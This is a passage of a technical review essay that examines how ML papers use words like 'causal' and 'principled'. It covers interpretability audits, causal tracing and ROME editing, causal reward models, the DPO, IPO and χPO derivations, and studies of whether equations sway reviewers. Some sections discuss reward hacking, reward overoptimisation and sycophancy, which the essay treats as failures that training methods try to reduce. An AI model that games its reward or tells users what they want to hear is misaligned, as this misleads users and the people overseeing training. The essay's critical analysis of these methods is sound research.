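| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 explicitly but without a basis for identification, 8 implicitly | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper state identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all | 57% | 0.26 |
| Is there a test that could refute the claim? | 0 yes, 3 partly, 7 no | 77% | 0.52 |
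| Do validation results stand in for assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no | 77% | 0.43 |

Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On identification assumptions, the coders agreed on 57% of the papers, compared with about 42% expected by chance. They disagreed about whether an informal remark on limitations counts as a partial statement.

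Lin and Liu checked papers for what they call "validation metric substitution". For example, a paper might report that a circuit reproduces the model's outputs and treat this as proof that the circuit causes them, without saying why no other part of the network could. Both papers that avoided this were critiques of existing methods. Of the 30 papers sampled, 19 made the substitution under a strict rule for resolving the coders' disagreements, and 26 did under a permissive one. Under the strict rule, all six papers on sparse autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction made it, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu attribute the difference to earlier papers on the pitfalls of patching. They warn that the exact counts depend on the coding rules and don't estimate how common the problem is.

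They place more confidence in the finding that none of the 30 papers has a dedicated section on identification assumptions. That confidence is misplaced, because the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section could hardly appear. One of the authors repeated the coding on 20 of the papers and got the same result, but also read only abstracts. The only evidence from main texts is therefore the audit of ten papers by a single coder, who found no such section. Even if those ten had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with about a quarter of all papers having one.

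Researchers can also be aware of the problem without writing a section on it. Lin and Liu criticise a well-known 2023 paper on a circuit in GPT-2 for not stating that the circuit includes all the causal pathways, but Joshi and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that several pathways can produce the same behaviour. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement between coders strengthens their case, since clear statements would have been easy to code. But vague coding rules, or abstracts too short to settle the question, would also produce low agreement.

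Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. They compared each claim with what its method could support and found 53.5% worded too strongly. Treating some common phrases as convention lowers this to 47%. Claims in abstracts were no worse than claims elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the wording.

A language model did the main coding, and seven models then classified the same claims, with only moderate agreement. The coding scheme also counts "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual claims, even if the paper later qualifies them. Yet elsewhere Joshi and colleagues explain that uniqueness is a separate problem from the three levels. The study therefore measures how far a reader could over-interpret a sentence, as they say themselves, and doesn't show that half of the findings are wrong.

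Lin and Liu want authors to disclose their identification assumptions. Their comparison with economics works for claims that a circuit is complete, unique or the carrier of a concept, but less well for the effect of a patch alone, which the experiment identifies by design.

### Causal tracing and where to edit a fact

An accurate causal result can still support a wrong decision, as an episode from 2022 and 2023 shows. ROME is a method that changes a fact in a language model by editing one layer's weights, for instance so that the model places the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. Its developers reasoned that a fact should be edited where the model stores it, and they chose the layer using causal tracing, the form of patching in the Space Needle example. Averaged over many facts, restoring activations in the early-to-middle layers had the largest effect, so ROME edited a layer in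 that range, by default layer 6 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J.

Hase and colleagues tested this reasoning on 652 facts for which GPT-J gave the correct answer. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect and the success of an edit at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing finds the right place, edits should work better where the tracing effect is larger. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

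That result alone is weaker than it looks, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing effects added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of tracing's best results came from a task built to resemble it, in which the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy prompt.

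Hase and colleagues concluded that causal tracing shows which activations carry information about a fact during a run, but not which weights someone editing the model should change. An edit at one layer may override information that the model adds at others. They did not conclude that tracing is invalid, as it had correctly identified the last word of the subject as a good position for edits. They studied only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

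*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested the reverse inference, that if editing part of a model changes a behaviour, the behaviour is located there. The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Following earlier work, Wang and Veitch selected the 16 heads whose activations best predicted whether an answer was truthful. A simple edit to those heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads often did nothing. This looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

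The evidence for localization disappeared when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location. Random sets of 16 heads then often did as well as the selected set, and both came close to fine-tuning the whole model. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five matched full fine-tuning, and none of the five was good at predicting truthfulness. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence about where the model encodes a behaviour.

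Newer work mostly still uses causal tracing but no longer relies on it to choose a layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives an example in which tracing places the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The best layers for editing were in the same general region that tracing identified but didn't match it exactly, so they chose the layers by measuring edit success directly. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) combines tracing with tests on the weights, such as transplanting them between models, before choosing where to remove a person's identity from a model.

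Knowing the location may still help if the location is right. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people. Training on each group of people could change only that group's preselected 5% of the eligible weights. Existing methods for removing such details performed well when judged by the models' answers, but they mostly missed the right weights, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple method aimed at the right weights erased the details and resisted the attacks. Ordinary training has no such restriction, so a fact learned that way may not be stored in so few weights.

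### Two causal reward models

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses "causal reward model" to mean a reward model that ignores a chosen irrelevant feature, such as length. Its causal graph links the prompt-response pair, the true reward, the human label and the irrelevant feature. One arrow runs directly from the irrelevant feature to the label, because people may choose an answer for its length.

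Wang and colleagues aim for counterfactual invariance, which means that a response would get the same score if its length had been different and everything unaffected by length had stayed the same. They consider such alternative responses too hard to write, so they use a consequence of invariance instead, which is that scores should be statistically independent of length. They sort responses into bins by length and add to the training loss a penalty that grows as the bins' score distributions diverge.

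They acknowledge that independence is only a necessary condition. Suppose half of the questions are about cooking and half about law. Short answers score 0 on cooking and 1 on law, and long answers score the reverse. Half of the scores in each length bin are 0 and half are 1, so the penalty is zero, yet changing an answer's length changes its score. If longer answers in the data really are better, the penalty also removes some of that difference in quality from the scores.

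A second version applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses. Wang and colleagues added this conditional version for practical reasons and did not derive it from the graph. The conditional version did best in their test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They planted the phrase "Yes, you are right" in 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. With an ordinary reward model, the trained policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of the test prompts. The conditional penalty reduced this to 19.8%, and the unconditional one to 62.6%. The prompt template has the user suggest the correct answer, so the phrase is true. The test therefore measures the removal of a planted phrase and is weak evidence about agreeing with false statements.

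Wang and colleagues also trained models to classify reviews after linking all positive examples to one topic. On Yelp reviews, the conditional penalty nearly eliminated the bias and raised accuracy to at least 97%. On IMDB film reviews, the same penalty lowered average accuracy from about 74% to 61% for reviews that didn't mention the topic and to 58% for those that did. The unconditional penalty raised both to 88%. The graph doesn't explain this reversal. In a test of discrimination, both versions reduced the average bias score, from 0.121 to 0.084 and 0.058.

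McDermott's renaming check works well here, because "a reward model with a penalty for score differences between groups" describes everything the training does and is enough to predict that the model will rely less on the grouped feature. Fairness researchers call the same independence condition demographic parity, and they don't need a causal graph to use it. The graph adds a reason for choosing the condition and helps show when it is insufficient. To support the causal name, researchers would need to rewrite answers at different lengths with the same content and check that their scores stay the same.

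The word "causal" also hides a judgement about what people ought to prefer. In the graph, length directly causes the human label, so the penalty trains the model to ignore a real cause of people's choices. Wang and colleagues call length "spurious" because they think it shouldn't count. They may well be right, but data on causes can't settle that question. They explain in a footnote that the "true" in their phrase about learning "true" causality refers to what the user believes is true.

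*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) changes the training data instead of adding a penalty. In its causal graph, the true reward depends only on the question and a few causal attributes of the answer, such as factual accuracy. All other attributes are spurious, and the method doesn't require a list of them. The method, Crome, uses another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to name the causal attributes and rewrite answers to make one attribute better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version in each pair.

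Crome also creates neutral pairs by attaching two answers to an unrelated question and labelling them a tie. Neither answer is relevant, so the reward model should learn to ignore differences such as length and style. The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when both answers get the same score, and rises to 1.13 when the scores differ by 2.

On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better answer, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained with Crome scored 87.8%, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary reward model and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. The largest gain over RRM was in safety, from 74.7% to 87.1%. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Crome's overall gain over RRM was only 1.1 percentage points, and its accuracy on difficult chat questions was 3.1 points lower than RRM's.

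Crome can be described without causal terms as training a reward model on targeted rewrites by a stronger model, Gemini, and on pairs of answers matched with the wrong question and labelled as ties. We would expect much of the improvement from this alone, because the rewrites pass on some of Gemini's knowledge of what makes an answer good. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the weaker Gemma 3 27B, the gain over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. They take the remaining gain as a sign that the causal method contributes something beyond the rewriting model's knowledge. But Gemma 3 27B is also larger than the reward model it helps to train, so its knowledge could explain the remaining gain too.

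The ablation by Srivastava and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Crome trained with only the causal pairs did worse than every version that included neutral pairs. The version that did best on RewardBench uses unrelated questions, which they themselves call an "intervention free solution". The paper does not compare Crome with a reward model trained on equally many rewrites for which Gemini was told only to make the whole answer better or worse. If that model did as well, separating the causal attributes would have contributed nothing.

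The causal account predicts, more clearly than the plain description does, that a reward model that has learned what matters should also resist superficial changes it wasn't trained on. Srivastava and colleagues tested 23 such changes, including paraphrases and irrelevant code, and Crome did better than the alternatives on 21 of them. This is good evidence of robustness, although other kinds of varied training data might also produce that robustness.

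They also prove that, in an idealised setting, the error in learning the true reward grows only slowly with the number of spurious attributes. The theorem assumes that each rewrite flips exactly one causal attribute and leaves the spurious ones unchanged. But when they discuss their experiments, they say that changing a causal attribute can change spurious ones, as when a clearer answer becomes longer. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the rewrites that a language model produces.

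### What the theory of identification can add

Joshi and colleagues want interpretability researchers to use causal theory as well as its vocabulary. Their main example is the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. A theorem specifies how varied these differences must be to recover the concepts, apart from their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method cannot separate them. A researcher can check for this before training and collect different pairs if necessary.

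The same reasoning applies to reward models. If every longer answer in a dataset is also more accurate, we cannot tell from the labels alone whether people chose answers for their length or their accuracy. Wang and colleagues' penalty doesn't solve this problem, because it acts on the same data. Crome's rewrites are meant to supply the missing variation, and their value depends on how well the language model can change one attribute without changing others.

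Neel Nanda and colleagues took a more pragmatic view in 2025, arguing that researchers should judge interpretability methods by how well they perform on measurable tasks chosen to serve a larger goal. By that standard, it may not matter whether an explanation is unique. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task supports a broader claim only if it rules out explanations that would work there and fail elsewhere. They cite probes that lose accuracy when the data change and edited facts that revert when the prompt is paraphrased.

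Researchers found most of these failures through experiments and used the theory to explain them afterwards. A guarantee of recovering a feature doesn't show that the model uses it, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, so researchers still have to intervene on the feature. They list as an open question whether causal theory can predict in advance which prompts an edit will carry over to.

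## What does calling a method "principled" tell the reader?

"Principled" belongs to no particular theory, so a reader can't look up what it requires and compare that with the method, as they could for "trust region", "Bayesian" or "causal". Researchers who call their method principled may mean that they derived it from an objective they wrote down, that a theorem covers it, or that it is less arbitrary than the method it replaces. Any one of these can be true without the others. "Theoretically grounded" is just as vague. "Provably" is more specific because it implies a theorem, but the word alone doesn't give the theorem's conditions.

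### Four abstracts

The meaning of "principled" varies across the abstracts of four post-training papers. In one, Qi and colleagues introduce DPPO, their replacement for PPO's clipping. In another, Ou and colleagues introduce their training method for diffusion language models. The other two abstracts are from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) and the February 2025 revision of *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024). Four hand-picked abstracts can't show how common each meaning is.

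| Paper | Words in the abstract | Closest meaning | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | "more principled constraint" | less arbitrary than a rival | an estimate of the distance between policies replaces the probability ratio |
| Ou and colleagues | "principled RL framework" | derived from an objective | a bound on the probability of a whole response, with a later repair |
| Gopalan and colleagues | "in a principled manner" | derived, with a theorem for a limiting case | an analysis that holds when the KL penalty is strong |
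| Huang and colleagues | "provably robust to overoptimization" | covered by a guarantee | a theorem with stated assumptions |

Qi and colleagues also call DPPO's two estimates of the divergence between policies "principled lower bounds". Here a theorem does support the word "principled". The simpler estimate merges all the tokens that the model didn't sample into one category. Merging can only hide differences between the policies, so the estimate never exceeds the true total variation. Whenever DPPO blocks an update, then, the policy has moved beyond the threshold. But a trust region also has to ensure that the updates it allows are small, and a lower bound can't ensure this because the true divergence may be larger than the estimate.

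Ou and colleagues started from a derivation and then had to change the result. A diffusion language model has no convenient formula for the probability of a response, so they use the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the logarithm of that probability. The training objective uses the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, which they estimate as exp(new ELBO − old ELBO). They found this version "practically unusable". If the ELBO of a 400-token response rises by 0.05 per token, the difference is 20 and the estimated ratio is about 485 million. Dividing the difference by the response's length before exponentiating works well in training and gives a ratio of 1.05, but this is the 400th root of the quantity in the derivation.

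Ou and colleagues support their final design with an ablation on Sudoku puzzles. They tested two definitions of an action, a token or a whole response, with each of two ways of estimating probabilities. Training was fast and stable only when they treated the whole response as the action and used the ELBO to estimate probabilities. They write that their ablations confirm a "stable and principled foundation", but of these two properties, an ablation can show only stability. The reader also can't tell from the word "principled" how much the method will help. With one 8-billion-parameter model, the method solved an average of 86.0% of Sudoku puzzles, against 23.1% for the best earlier method in the comparison, but only 39.5% of the MATH problems, against 37.7%.

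### Deriving the DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) calls its method "theoretically-justified", and the derivation of DPO is short enough to check. It begins with the Bradley-Terry model of how people choose. Each answer y to a prompt has a hidden reward r(y), and a person prefers y to another answer y′ with probability

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

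A reward difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The derivation therefore assumes that people's preferences fit this curve.

The derivation next uses the policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward, π*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)/Z. This policy is optimal among all probability distributions, so the derivation assumes a model with unlimited capacity, which the paper calls a "general non-parametric policy class". Such a model could give any answer any probability without changing its behaviour on other prompts. The reference policy must also give every answer a probability above zero.

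Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β × ln(π*(y)/ref(y)) + β × ln Z.

Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so subtracting one reward from the other removes it. The Bradley-Terry model becomes

P(y beats y′) = σ(β × ln(π*(y)/ref(y)) − β × ln(π*(y′)/ref(y′))).

This formula contains no rewards, only probabilities that a language model can supply. DPO replaces π* with the policy in training, π, and looks for the policy that makes people's recorded choices most probable. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

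−ln σ(β × [ln(π(w)/ref(w)) − ln(π(l)/ref(l))]).

Minimising this loss recovers π* only if the comparisons cover the relevant responses, because a response that never appears in a comparison has no term in the loss.

When the assumptions hold, the result is exact. In the earlier two-answer example with β = 0.5, the KL-penalised optimum gave the second answer a probability of 45%. That answer's reward is higher by 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model people choose it 73% of the time. On such data, DPO's average loss is 0.693 at the reference policy and reaches its minimum, 0.582, when the policy gives the second answer that same 45%.

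### When one answer always wins

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that DPO has the same optimum as the two-stage method, which fits a Bradley-Terry reward model and then maximises its score with a KL penalty. This holds for any preferences, including those that don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. They are infinite if one answer always wins.

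Suppose the reference policy gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5. The table shows the optimal probability of the first answer under DPO and under identity preference optimisation (IPO), the alternative that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose.

| How often people choose the first answer | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 53.5% | 57.4% | 50.7% |
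| 99% | 99% | 61.3% | 62.0% | 51.2% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 71.5% | 62.2% | 51.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 62.2% | 51.2% |

With β = 10, the KL penalty should keep the policy near the reference. It does when 80% of people choose the first answer, but it has no effect when everyone does. Unanimous results are more likely in small samples. If the true rate is 80%, the first answer wins all three of three comparisons 51% of the time. DPO's optimal policy for that sample gives the first answer a probability of 100%, whatever the value of β, when it should be 53.5% at β = 10. Preference datasets often record only one choice per pair, so every pair looks unanimous.

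The two-stage method has the same optimum as DPO but seldom reaches it. Developers regularise the reward model, which makes it underfit, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this underfitting crucial. The algebra behind DPO's removal of the reward model as redundant compares only the optima, so it does not account for the benefit of underfitting.

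IPO uses the probability of winning where DPO in effect uses its log-odds. When that probability rises from 99% to 99.99%, an increase of less than 0.01, the log-odds double from 4.6 to 9.2. Both losses depend on how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the winning answer than that of the losing one, relative to the reference policy. IPO's loss pulls this difference towards 1/(2β), whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the difference grows. In a test with three possible answers and one comparison for each pair, DPO put all its probability on the answer that had won both its comparisons, at every β tried. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty for moving away from it was strong.

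That test involved no language model. Gopalan and colleagues later compared the two methods on real ones, with mixed results. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on general preference data, IPO led to higher accuracy than DPO on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge (31.7% to 27.1%). But when they trained a small Qwen3 model on MMLU-Pro questions, DPO improved accuracy by 53.1% and IPO by 47.5%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call IPO "theoretically justified", and *Direct Preference Optimization* describes DPO in almost the same words. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses "principled" to describe mathematical convenience. It studies IPO because the method's optimum has an explicit formula, which allows "principled analyses".

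Preferences can also fail to fit any set of rewards. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) notes that people whose individual preferences are consistent can have average preferences that form a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward. DPO's optimum is then the reference policy, just as it would be if nobody had a preference.

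### What the comparisons leave open

DPO's loss depends on the ratio of two probabilities, and a ratio can rise while both probabilities fall. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred answer 0.10, the rejected answer 0.10 and all other answers together 0.80. If training moves these to 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the loss with β = 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.18, even though the preferred answer becomes half as likely. Moving them to 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40 would give the same loss, because the data include no comparisons with the other answers.

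In 2024, several groups reported this drop, and Gopalan and colleagues cite both experiments and analyses of single gradient steps. The drop doesn't contradict the derivation, in which comparing each answer with the others would determine how much probability it should have. A real dataset has only two answers for most prompts, out of an enormous number of possible ones.

Training can also change behaviour on prompts outside the preference data. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) found that training on conversations with either DPO or IPO significantly lowered scores on common-sense reasoning and mathematics. The paper attributes the drop to a failure of the KL penalty. Its own method, which adds a separate penalty for drifting from the reference model, kept the scores up. IPO's correction for unanimous preferences doesn't help, because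 the preference data doesn't cover these prompts.

Huang and colleagues study the same gap as a cause of reward overoptimisation. They measure coverage by averaging π(y)/ref(y) over the answers that the policy π generates. If the reference policy gives an answer with probability 0.001 and the new policy always gives it, the average is 1,000. A thousand answers sampled from the reference policy would include that answer about once, so its estimated reward is little better than a guess. Yet KL(policy ‖ reference) is only 6.9, because it grows with the logarithm of the ratio. Huang and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is too weak to keep a policy away from answers whose rewards are uncertain.

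χPO replaces ln z in DPO's loss with z + ln z, where z is π(y)/ref(y), and caps the resulting difference between the preferred and rejected answers. With a maximum reward of 1 and β = 0.1, the KL-penalised optimum can multiply an answer's probability by up to about 22,000. The corresponding limit for χPO is about 11, ignoring constant factors. How much data DPO needs depends on the worst-covered policy the model could become, while χPO's requirement depends only on the coverage of the policy one wants to match.

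This is the sense in which χPO is "provably robust". The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a model able to represent the optimum of the new objective, and a limit on the rewards that its policies imply. Up to a constant, it bounds the shortfall in reward by

V × exp(2R) × √(C × ln(N/δ)/n),

where R is the largest possible reward, V the limit on the implied rewards, C the coverage coefficient, N the number of policies the model can represent, δ the allowed chance of failure and n the number of comparisons.

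The bound is very loose for a language model. If R = V = 1, C = 2, the constant is 1, and every setting of a billion 16-bit parameters counts as a separate policy, the bound drops below 1, the largest possible shortfall, only with about 1.2 trillion comparisons. A more refined count of policies could lower this figure considerably. The theorem is much more informative about how the error depends on coverage than about how any particular model will perform. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best β requires quantities that nobody knows in advance. They also prove that this kind of guarantee is impossible for preferences in general, so it depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

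### When the model cannot represent the optimum

A language model has billions of parameters but far more possible prompt-response pairs, so raising the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others. Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that has three answers and one parameter, θ. The answers have probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, and their rewards are 1, 2 and 0. At the start θ is 0, so each answer has probability one third and the average reward is 1.

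Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. People prefer the first 73% of the time, and with β = 1, DPO fits this by raising θ to about 1. The probability of the first answer rises to 67%, but that of the second, the best one, drops to 9%, and the average reward falls to 0.85. The KL-penalised objective is highest when θ is about −1, where the best answer has a probability of 66% and the average reward is 1.42. If most comparisons had been between the first two answers, DPO would have moved θ to about −0.5 and raised the average reward to 1.20.

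In this example, the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the data are unlimited and the reference policy covers every answer, so the only assumption that fails is that the policy has enough capacity. DPO then finds the best compromise for the pairs it is trained on, and whether that compromise is good depends on which pairs were chosen. The two-stage method avoids this problem if its reward model is accurate, because the reward model can represent the three rewards even though the policy can't represent the ideal distribution.

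The example proves that the failure is possible, but not that it matters in models with billions of parameters. AuxDPO, the fix Gopalan and colleagues propose, provides indirect evidence that it does. It gives each answer in the training data an extra adjustable number, so that the loss can fit preferences the policy can't represent. A penalty discourages adjustments that would change the KL-penalised optimum. In the same test of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AuxDPO scored 39.3% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 27.1% for DPO and 25.4% before training. It usually beat the alternatives in other tests, though IPO did better in one test of a 1-billion-parameter model.

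These gains fit the theory, but the extra numbers could also have produced them by absorbing noisy labels, which would reduce overfitting even in a model with ample capacity. Keeping the numbers and dropping the penalty on them would help separate the two explanations. The theorem behind AuxDPO assumes unlimited data, a strong KL penalty and an exact constraint on the numbers, while the code uses a finite dataset and only penalises violations of the constraint.

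### What a derivation can establish

Lipton and Steinhardt call the flawed convergence theorem for the Adam optimiser "perhaps unnecessary" in an applied paper. The theorem's guarantee can fail even on a very simple convex problem of the kind it was meant to cover. Adam divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. Suppose the gradient is +3 on one step and −1 on the next two, over and over. The average gradient is positive, so the parameter should decrease. If the running average keeps only 10% of its previous value at each step, and Adam uses no momentum, the scaled gradients are about +1.05, −0.76 and −0.97. These sum to −0.68, so the parameter increases. With the much longer running average that developers normally use, the scaling hardly changes between steps and the parameter decreases as it should.

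Developers could not learn from the theorem or its refutation how well Adam would train a network. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used Adam for the experiments in their critique of DPO.

DPO's derivation shows that, under its assumptions, minimising the loss gives the KL-penalised optimum, and that a reward model isn't needed to define that optimum. It can't show whether the assumptions are close enough to true for a given model and dataset, or whether training will get near the minimum. Those questions need experiments, as does any claim that one method beats another after equal tuning. Even when a method clearly wins, an ablation is needed to show that the derived part caused the improvement.

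The best argument for deriving a loss is that the derivation makes its assumptions visible, so other researchers can correct them. IPO came from examining what happens to the log-odds when preferences are unanimous, χPO from replacing the KL penalty, and AuxDPO from dropping the assumption of unlimited capacity. A loss found by trial and error would not have given researchers these starting points. But some of the early evidence that preferred answers lose probability came from experiments rather than derivations, and readers can find the assumptions only by reading the mathematics, not from the label "theoretically-justified".

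*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) shows how an author can be more specific. It drops the requirement that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry curve but still assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy. It says its theorems "do not formally analyze" the case where the model can't, and describes the extra condition such an analysis would need.

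## Do equations and theoretical words sway reviewers?

Many researchers believe that theory helps a paper through peer review, in which other researchers score a submission and recommend whether a conference or journal should publish it. This belief combines three claims that need separate evidence: that technical dressing, meaning equations or terms that contribute nothing to the paper's argument, raises reviewers' scores; that reviewers ask authors for theory; and that authors add theory because they expect reviewers to want it. That expectation may be wrong, so the presence of unnecessary theorems in a paper doesn't show that they raise its scores.

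Lipton and Steinhardt report that early in Lipton's PhD, an experienced postdoc read one of his papers and told him it needed more equations. The postdoc was describing how reviewing works, not endorsing it. They add that equations tend to persuade reviewers of a paper's technical depth even when the equations are hard to decipher. The anecdote shows that at least one experienced researcher gave a student this advice, but Lipton and Steinhardt don't report whether he followed it or what the reviewers thought of the paper.

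They also speculate that inexperienced reviewers may be easier to fool with spurious theorems, and that overworked ones may fall back on a mental checklist. But they say reviewers who see strong benchmark results may feel that they have to accept a paper even if its arguments are weak. If so, theorems and theoretical vocabulary add little to a paper with excellent results and matter mainly for borderline papers.

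### Nonsense mathematics in abstracts

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested whether meaningless mathematics makes research look better. Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics to social science and suspected that people there held equations in too much awe. He recruited 200 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them $0.50 each for about five minutes' work. All said they had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research reports.

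Each participant rated the quality of two real abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence to one of them, chosen at random, that presented an equation as a mathematical model of "sequential effects". The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and neither abstract mentioned anything the equation's symbols could stand for.

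The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average. The gain varied by field, as the table shows. (The 95% intervals follow from the means and standard deviations that Eriksson reports.)

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
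| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

Eriksson concludes that people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine didn't show the effect. The evidence for medicine is very weak, because a sample of 16 people is too small to distinguish a gain of zero from a gain of ten. General experience of research didn't protect people, since participants who had read over 100 reports showed at least as strong an effect as those who had read 10 to 100.

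The added sentence included both an equation and a claim that the researchers had developed a model, which sounds like extra work. A control sentence with the same claim but no equation would have shown how much of the gain came from the mathematics.

Most reviewers of alignment papers have technical degrees, and the group most like them in this experiment showed no gain. That is some evidence against the claim that equations impress reviewers, but the result doesn't fully apply to them. Only 12% of the participants had a PhD, and they judged abstracts outside their own field, with no responsibility for the decision. The manipulation was also crude. The theory in an alignment paper is more often a correct theorem that doesn't cover the method as used, or a vacuous bound, than nonsense. A reader with a physics degree will notice a meaningless equation, but has to plug numbers into a valid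 bound to see that it is vacuous.

### Irrelevant neuroscience in explanations

Psychologists have studied a similar effect with neuroscience far more often. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings. The good ones gave a reason for the finding, and the bad ones only restated it. Some versions of each also included irrelevant information about the brain. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. The version with brain information began by attributing the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe.

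Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class. It did not raise those ratings among 48 neuroscience experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with the added material.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, ran two further tests. In the first, 887 biology and biochemistry students over 15 years each rated one version of one of the original explanations from −2 to 2. The good explanation scored 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad one scored close to zero either way. Adding neuroscience therefore lowered ratings, if anything. Results differed so much between year groups that the pattern became stable only after about 400 ratings.

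The second test was a preregistered online study with 430 participants and 18 findings. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with little expertise. According to the fitted model, it doubled the odds of a higher rating among people whose highest qualification was a high school diploma, about as much as replacing a bad explanation with a good one. It raised the odds by only about 9% among people with a degree in the natural sciences, and cut them by about 40% among postdocs and professors in neuroscience and related fields. These figures assume that the effect changes steadily from one level of expertise to the next. Some experts still gave two or three points out of a possible three to explanations that only repeated the result.

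The best estimate of the average effect comes from a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*. It combined 60 experiments with 13,088 participants and found that neuroscience raised ratings by 0.25 standard deviations. If the same shift occurred in peer review at a conference that accepts the top 25% of papers by score, a typical paper's chance of acceptance would rise from 25% to about 34%.

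But there are several reasons to expect a smaller effect in peer review. Bennett and McLaughlin found signs of publication bias, so null results were probably less likely to be published. The results also varied so much that the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.22 to 0.72. Effects were weaker when each person judged only the plain or the embellished material than when people compared both, and a reviewer normally sees only one version of a paper. They were also weaker for jury verdicts and ratings of how convincing something was than for ratings of satisfaction, and a recommendation to accept or reject a paper is more like a verdict than a rating of satisfaction.

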